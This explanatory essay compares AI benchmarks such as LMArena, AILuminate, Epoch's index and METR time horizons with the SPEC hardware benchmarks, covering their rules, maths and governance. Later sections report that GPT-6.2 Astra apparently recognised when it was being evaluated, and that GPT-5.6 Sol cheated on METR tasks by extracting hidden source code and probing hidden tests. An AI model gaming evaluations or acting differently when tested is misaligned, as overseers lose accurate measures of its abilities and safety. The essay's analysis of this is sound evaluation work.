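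Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Cognition writes FrontierCode's rules, holds its tasks and publishes its scores. Cognition reports that FrontierCode accepts bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro, but this is its own measurement. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the benchmark "Not enough info". OpenAI and Anthropic have no vote in FrontierCode, whereas AMD had one in BAPCo before resigning over SYSmark.

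### Private variants on LMArena

LMArena avoids leaked answers by having no fixed questions. Visitors type whatever they like, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena converts the votes into ratings, scaled so that a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

Developers could also test unreleased models there under invented names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they abandoned.

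Publishing only the best score creates a bias even if nobody cheats. If 27 variants are equally good and chance moves their ratings with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. SPEC's rule that testers must report the median or the slower run is meant to prevent this kind of selection. Further votes after release would gradually correct a score that was high by luck, but not one that was high because the developer had picked a variant that suited the tastes of LMArena's visitors.

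Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from LMArena's contests, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than 30%. When they trained a model on such data, its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They measured this on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar questions with an AI judge, so the gain on LMArena itself might be smaller. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete in LMArena's rankings.

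LMArena replied that its policy on private testing was public and that a company that submits fewer variants is not being treated unfairly. It rejected the proposal to publish scores for unreleased models because the public cannot try them, but it was open to changing how often each model appears. Equal permission to test is little help to a small developer that can afford to test only two variants when Meta can afford to test 27.

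LMArena had tightened its rules earlier that month, after Meta advertised the rating of an experimental Llama 4 model that was tuned for conversation and differed from the one it released. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer. The TPC had required sellers to test products that customers could buy, for much the same reason.

### AILuminate's reference models

MLCommons also runs AILuminate, which measures how often a chatbot gives harmful answers. It tests safety rather than capability, but it borrows more from hardware benchmarks than most capability evaluations do. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version, which covers 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. MLCommons released about 12,000 prompts for practice and kept about 12,000 hidden for official tests. AI models judge the answers.

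The grade depends on a comparison with reference models, much as a SPECratio depends on a reference machine. Suppose that the reference gives harmful answers to 4% of the prompts:

| Harmful answers | Compared with the reference | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1% | (fixed limit) | Excellent |
| 0.1% to 2% | Less than half as many | Very Good |
| 2% to 6% | Half to one and a half times as many | Good |
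| 6% to 12% | Up to three times as many | Fair |
| Over 12% | More than three times as many | Poor |

At the launch in December 2024, models from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft earned "Very Good", GPT-4o earned "Good", and none earned "Excellent". A grade is easier to understand than a percentage, and broad grades discourage companies from advertising a tiny lead. But they also hide real differences. For example, a model with 2.1% harmful answers could get the same grade as one with 5.9%. If MLCommons chose a safer reference, an unchanged model could drop a grade.

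Engineers, academics and civil-society groups developed AILuminate in an MLCommons working group, so its governance resembles MLPerf's. That makes it the closest thing in AI evaluation to a test that competitors write jointly. It may be easier to agree on what a chatbot should refuse than on which abilities matter most.

### Linking tests in the Epoch Capabilities Index

When models outgrow a test, its scores bunch together near 100%, and a new test cannot easily extend the old record. Epoch AI, a research organisation, links tests through models that have taken more than one of them, as textbook authors link SPEC's suites. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind its Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that each model has a single ability, C, and that each test has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a:

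score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. A steep test separates models of similar ability sharply. The following scores are invented, and both tests have a steepness of 1:

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | |
| B | 88% | 12% |
| C | | 50% |

1. Call the old test's difficulty 0. Model A scores 50%, so its ability is also 0.
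2. Model B's 88% on the old test puts its ability at 2.
3. Model B scores only 12% on the new test, so that test's difficulty must be 2 above its ability, or 4.
4. Model C scores 50% on the new test, so its ability is 4.

C is therefore as far ahead of B as B is ahead of A, although A and C have the same percentage. The formula also predicts that A would score about 2% on the new test.

If B had seen some of the old test's answers and would have scored 73% without them, its ability would be 1, the new test's difficulty would be 3, and C's ability would be 3 instead of 4. B's contamination would thus have raised C's rating even though C never took the old test, much as inflated Xalan scores could distort a link between SPEC suites. Epoch AI reduces this risk by fitting many models and tests at once, so that the link doesn't depend on any single score.

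The index sets its scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As with SPEC's reference machine, this choice doesn't affect which model is ahead. The index also assumes that each model has a single underlying ability, which matters more. SWE-2 beat Grok 4.7 on FrontierCode 1.1 but lost to it on FrontierCode 2.0. If one number described each model, the same model would be ahead on both versions, apart from chance. The index is therefore more useful for following general progress than for choosing a model for a particular job.

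### Models that recognise a test

Nvidia's engineers wrote code to make its driver recognise 3DMark03, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. It may notice that a task is unusually tidy or resembles published tests in its training data. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report that accompanies the model, found more signs than before that the model knew when it was being evaluated.

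Evaluators can't disguise a test as easily as Futuremark did, because they don't know exactly which clues a model uses to recognize one, and rewording a question may leave all those clues in place. They also can't remove a model's ability to recognize tests the way Nvidia could delete a few lines from a driver.

A model that recognises a test is a bigger problem for safety testing than for capability testing, because it may refuse a request that it would otherwise grant. AILuminate's hidden prompts would not prevent this. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, by contrast, the model would still have to work out the rules. A good safety result is less reassuring if the model recognised the test, even though recognition does not prove that it behaved differently.

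### Audits, binding rules and withdrawn results

None of these tests has an equivalent of the TPC's auditors. ARC Prize comes closest, because it tests the models itself and three academics review its methods, though they do not check individual results. The foundation accepts and discloses donations from AI companies, and it bars staff with a personal interest in a company from decisions about that company.

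The rules of AI tests rarely bind the companies that advertise the scores, unlike those of SPEC and the TPC. ARC Prize labels its two setups in its reports, but it does not require developers who quote the higher score to quote the lower one too. Developers also choose their own test conditions, as Arnav found for SWE-bench Verified.

Benchmarks also rarely withdraw results, though more of them now have the power to do so. Terminal-Bench removes submissions that involved cheating and decides case by case whether the organisation may submit again. ARC Prize may invalidate a score, announce the decision and permanently exclude the developer. Both can act only on their own leaderboards, so a developer can leave a withdrawn score in a press release, as sellers did with their SPEC89 scores.

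A joint industry body could write rules for claims about AI capability scores. The body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google discussed in 2026 is mainly about safety. To do for capability scores what SPEC did for processor speed, its members would also have to agree on how to run the tests and let their competitors inspect the results.

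## Does SPEC's record show that AI capability can be measured?

AI tests can borrow SPEC's run rules, but good rules don't guarantee that a score measures a model's general ability. Church and Alonso argue that SPEC's record is a reason for optimism. They build on "Lessons from SPEC", Mashey's 2021 talk to language-processing researchers.

### The argument from general-purpose machines

Their argument runs as follows:

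1. SPEC supports statements about computers in general, such as the 50,000-fold gain in speed, without saying who will use the computers or for what.
2. Foundation models, which are large AI models that people adapt to many tasks, are general-purpose products in the same way.
3. It should therefore be possible to make similar statements about foundation models.

Church and Alonso support the second step with the history of the microprocessor. In 1969 the calculator company Busicom ordered a set of twelve chips from Intel. Designing a chip was expensive, so Intel built one programmable chip that could do all twelve jobs and also be sold to other customers. Foundation models are so expensive to train that their developers likewise need many kinds of customers. Writing prompts or training a model further on one's own data is comparable to programming the chip.

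According to Church and Alonso, SPEC scores grew by 52% a year from 1986 to 2003 but by only 3.5% a year from 2015 to 2018. A similarly long record for AI could show whether progress was slowing.

Church and Alonso call SPEC an "existence proof", but it proves only that people can summarise the speed of general-purpose machines. The argument extends to AI capability only if capability resembles speed in the respects that made SPEC work. Even for speed, SPEC has moved away from a single number. Church and Alonso write that SPEC originally proposed two numbers and that customers wanted one, but in fact SPEC went from one to two when it replaced the SPECmark with separate integer and floating-point scores. CPU 2026 has four suites, each with its own score.

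### SuperGLUE and one unusual task

In his talk, Mashey examined SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks from 2019. It had replaced an earlier set, GLUE, because a year of progress had left models little room to improve, which reminded Mashey of SPEC's early days. In 2021 the model at the top of the SuperGLUE leaderboard was ERNIE 3.0, from the Chinese company Baidu, and its average score was higher than the human one. These are the scores, with the two results averaged for tasks that have two:

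| Task | Humans | ERNIE 3.0 | ERNIE ÷ humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions | 89.0 | 91.0 | 1.02 |
| CB: is the writer committed to a claim? | 97.4 | 98.9 | 1.02 |
| COPA: causes and effects | 100 | 97.4 | 0.97 |
| MultiRC: questions with several right answers | 66.9 | 75.9 | 1.14 |
| ReCoRD: missing names in news stories | 91.5 | 94.5 | 1.03 |
| RTE: does one sentence imply another? | 93.6 | 92.6 | 0.99 |
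| WiC: does a word keep its meaning? | 80.0 | 77.4 | 0.97 |
| WSC: what does a pronoun refer to? | 100 | 97.3 | 0.97 |
| Average | 89.8 | 90.6 | |

Mashey objected that the average mixes different units. Some scores are accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. Others are F1, which combines the share of correct answers that a system finds with the share of its answers that are correct, so a point of F1 is not equivalent to a point of accuracy.

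He also found that the machine's lead depended on MultiRC. Without that task, humans lead by 93.1 to 92.7, while removing any other single task leaves ERNIE ahead. The most unusual figure is one of MultiRC's two scores, which credits a question only if the system judges every possible answer correctly. Humans scored 51.9% on it and ERNIE 63.2%. Removing only this score still leaves ERNIE ahead, by 92.2 to 91.7. Whether humans take the lead therefore depends on how much of MultiRC one removes, but a lead this fragile was not good evidence that machines understood language better than people.

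The tasks also split evenly, with humans ahead on four and ERNIE on four. Church and Alonso recommend finding out why. A computer that is faster on half the programs in a suite is the right choice for some buyers but not others, which its average score doesn't show.

Models have also learned to solve the Winograd Schema Challenge in ways that probably don't help with customers' work. The challenge uses pairs of sentences in which one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," "they" refers to the councilmen, but replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes it refer to the demonstrators. Researchers long believed that solving such puzzles would require general intelligence. Church and Alonso recommend retiring tasks once models learn to solve them in these unhelpful ways, much as SPEC dropped matrix300.

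### Scores relative to humans

Church and Alonso propose dividing each score by the human score and combining the ratios with a geometric mean, as SPEC does with running times. The ratios have no units, so Mashey's first objection no longer applies. The human baseline also cancels out in a comparison of two models, just as SPEC's reference machine does.

The problem with MultiRC remains, since ERNIE's geometric mean is 1.01 with the task and below 1 without it. Church and Alonso report the lower figure as 0.98, but the scores in the table give 0.996, which is practically a tie.

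A larger difficulty is that test scores stop at 100%. Humans scored 100% on COPA, so no model's ratio there can exceed 1. On WiC, where humans scored 80%, the limit is 1.25. A model far beyond human ability would therefore get almost the same ratios as one slightly better than people. It could get a high ratio only on tasks that people do badly.

The result can also depend on whether one counts right answers or mistakes. In this invented example, the last column divides human errors by the model's errors, so that a higher number is again better for the model:

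| | Humans | Model | Ratio of right answers | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 50% | 60% | 1.20 | 50 / 40 = 1.25 |
| Task 2 | 99% | 98% | 0.99 | 1 / 2 = 0.50 |
| Geometric mean | | | 1.09 | 0.79 |

The model is 9% better than humans by one calculation and 21% worse by the other. Running times don't have this problem, because halving the time is the same as doubling the speed.

A single score of zero also makes the whole geometric mean zero. This doesn't arise with SPEC, because a computer that can run a program eventually finishes it, but an AI model can fail every question in a hard test. One remedy is to add a small number to every score, but the result then depends on the number chosen. If a model equals humans on nine tasks and scores zero on a tenth, counting the zero as a ratio of 0.01 gives a mean of 0.63, while counting it as 0.001 gives 0.50. Church and Alonso expect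 fewer zeros when averaging over whole tasks than over single questions. That is true of easy tasks, but models do score zero on the hardest new tests, which are also the ones that distinguish good models from one another.

The proposal therefore works best for tasks on which humans and models both score in the middle. It improves on averaging unlike units, but it can't produce anything like a 50,000-fold gain.

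### A unit for capability

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the underlying objection that benchmark scores can't show how fast AI is improving. That requires a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. Benchmark scores can usually rank models, but a one-point gain may reflect a small advance or a huge one. Computer speed can be measured in seconds, so doubling it has a clear meaning for every buyer, even if some value it more than others.

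The best reply so far comes from METR, a research non-profit that measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the idea, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works, which is usually much less.

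METR gives people and models the same self-contained tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. Software checks the results. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful human times as the length of the task and then fits a curve for each model. If p is the chance of success, t the task's length and h the model's horizon, the curve is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₂(h / t)

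When t equals h, the right side is zero and p is 50%. The number b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of eight hours and b = 0.6, the model would complete 86% of one-hour tasks and 14% of 64-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 1.6 hours.

Unlike a percentage, a time horizon has no upper limit. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file, as it stood in October 2026:

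| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% confidence interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

METR published a new version with longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase every year.

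### How well human time works as a unit

The exact horizons are uncertain. METR's January 2026 task set had 228 tasks, 31 of them at least eight hours long. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of those 31, and the rest were estimates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that task set. It also says the human times are probably too long, because the people METR hired knew less about each task than someone who does similar work every day.

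The growth rate of the time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, whereas a large systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The growth rate could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because those tasks would then look too short. Nobody can check this from the published data.

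Equal multiples of human time may also not represent equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) compared 26 models on the 228 tasks. They allowed the relationship between human time and difficulty to be curved, whereas METR's formula assumes a straight line. They found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for the models as 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

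This is a serious objection to treating human time as a perfect unit, and it partly supports Lewis. But the flat stretch lies well below the horizons of current models, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Time horizons describe the trend in software work well, but they are a poor way to decide between two models released in the same month. A doubled horizon also does not mean twice the benefit. A model might need half as many human interventions but fail in more complicated ways, so that each intervention takes longer, as one of the method's main authors explains in a January note for METR (2026).

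### Work that needs a judge

SPEC uses only programs whose output a computer can check. Some AI work, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests, is just as easy to check. But much of what people want from a model, such as advice or a research plan, has no single right answer, so somebody has to judge it.

Leaving such work out is riskier for AI than for computers. Developers train models by rewarding success on tasks that software can grade, so models improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to check. According to the January note, test designers would have to make their tasks more realistic than the laboratories' own training tasks to avoid any overestimate of real performance. METR has also found that measured success drops substantially when people judge the whole piece of work and not just whether it passes automatic checks.

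METR's November update therefore included tasks that require judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

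People can measure work that has no exact answer, but the measurement depends on who judges it. METR's staff have high standards and particular needs, so other researchers might have found a use for some of the designs. Church and Alonso sensibly advise checking whether independent judges agree. If they do, a judged score can be nearly as repeatable as one checked against an exact answer, though it will cost far more and experts may share the same blind spots.

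### Uneven abilities

A faster processor speeds up most programs, so SPEC scores are useful even to a buyer whose software SPEC has never tested. There are exceptions, such as the supercomputer Fugaku, which ranks much higher on HPCG than on LINPACK. An AI model's performance can vary far more between kinds of task. The January note reports that time horizons are similar in mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model must use a computer by looking at the screen. Even among tasks that take people a similar time, between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

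An average can hide such differences completely. Zablah, Sosa-Díaz and Garcia-Loureiro point out in *Relevance and Evolution of Benchmarking in Computer Systems* (2025) that a machine with scores of 10, 100 and 1,000 has the same geometric mean as one that scores 100 on all three. SPEC publishes every program's result for this reason.

However, METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, even where the horizons were much shorter. It may therefore be possible to generalize about progress without generalizing about ability, because models can improve at most things over several years and still be much better at some than at others. For the same reason, the Epoch Capabilities Index is better suited to studying long-run progress than to choosing a model. Newer models usually beat much older ones on most tests, but a buyer normally compares the latest models. These have similar overall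 ability, so differences in particular skills matter more.

### Products that learn and change

With computers, engineers have to build their knowledge of a test into the product, as Intel's engineers did with its compiler, whereas an AI model can learn the answers itself or look for them during the test.

In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR (2026) could not give it a reliable time horizon. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The estimate depended on how METR treated such attempts:

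| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | (beyond the reliable range) |

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It normally counts cheating as failure, which resembles disqualifying a result that breaks the run rules. But this assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, and Cursor's experiment with SWE-bench Pro suggests that this assumption is often wrong. Evaluators can close the loopholes and test again, but a more capable model may find others they missed.

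The developer of a hosted model can also change the model, its instructions or its safety filters after a test without changing the model's name. The score is then accurate only for the version tested. Computers have less of this problem because a maker cannot alter a processor that a customer already owns, though new software may make it faster. AI developers can largely solve the problem by giving each version a fixed label and keeping old versions available. Downloadable weights are an even better solution, because anyone who has kept a copy can repeat the test years later, as people still can with a SPEC suite on an old computer.

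### Typical results and rare failures

Computer buyers mostly care about typical speed, because if one program runs slowly, its user just has to wait. But a safety evaluator may need to know whether a model will do something dangerous once in 10,000 attempts, and an average is almost useless for that.

Even a 99% success rate is hard to confirm. The January note estimates that METR would need about 300 very different tasks of each length. Simple probability shows why. A model that fails 1% of the time would still complete 300 independent tasks in a row with a probability of

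0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so 300 successes without a failure are just enough to rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. To rule out one failure in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 30,000 tasks. The tasks themselves would also have to be almost free of mistakes. If 2% of them were impossible because of errors in the test, even a perfect model would appear to fail 2% of the time.

MLPerf can afford even larger numbers when it checks its time limits, because each request takes milliseconds. METR's longest tasks take people days.

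Safety evaluators can avoid part of the problem by deliberately looking for failures, as the TPC's durability tests did for databases. Finding a failure is strong evidence of a problem, but finding none is weaker evidence that the system is safe, because the evaluator may have looked in the wrong places. SPEC's methods offer little help with this, and Church and Alonso don't claim they would, because they are asking what to buy.

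### Whether AI laboratories would cooperate

Mashey gives much of the credit for SPEC to cooperation between fierce competitors. By his account, SPEC began in a Silicon Valley bar whose owner told the engineers to come up with something better if they disliked the existing benchmarks. When they compared their tests, they found that they were all using the same programs, such as the GCC compiler, but with different inputs, so they were repeating each other's work and could not compare the results. When a journalist asked whether having computer companies write their own tests was letting foxes guard the hen house, Mashey answered, "Nobody is better than a fox at keeping other foxes from eating the hens."

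AI companies are in a similar position, since each runs the same tests in its own way, and their engineers presumably find this as tiresome as SPEC's founders did. The companies have also shown that they can take part in a joint exercise, as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did in the pilot assessment that became METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

But in that exercise each company dealt with METR and did not let its rivals inspect its work. The companies also keep control over what METR may publish. OpenAI had to approve the report on GPT-5.6 Sol and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, but it also says that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

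The limits were clearer in November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

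SPEC's members could disclose their compiler options while keeping their chip designs secret, and a rival could buy the machine and repeat the test. An AI laboratory could similarly disclose its prompts, tools, number of attempts and spending per task without revealing how it trained the model. Cooperation on these points looks achievable, because each company would gain if its rivals could no longer publish flattering comparisons. Companies are much less likely to let rivals search their training data for test questions, since they compete partly on that data. An outside body would probably have to search it in confidence, and rivals would have to trust its findings.

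### Testing one's own work

SPEC itself cautions that no standard benchmark can replace testing one's own application, which also limits Church and Alonso's first premise. Someone who mainly needs a fast network, for example, will learn little from a processor benchmark. The 50,000-fold gain describes performance on SPEC's programs, and it applies to other software only as far as that software behaves like them.

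SPEC's advice to test with one's own workload is easier for AI buyers to follow than for computer buyers. A company can try several hosted models on its own documents or code in an afternoon, without buying and installing a machine. Judging the answers takes longer, and small trials can mislead. If one model completes 14 of 20 tasks and another completes 11, chance could easily explain the difference. A published benchmark with hundreds of tasks can at least reduce the number of models that a buyer has to try.
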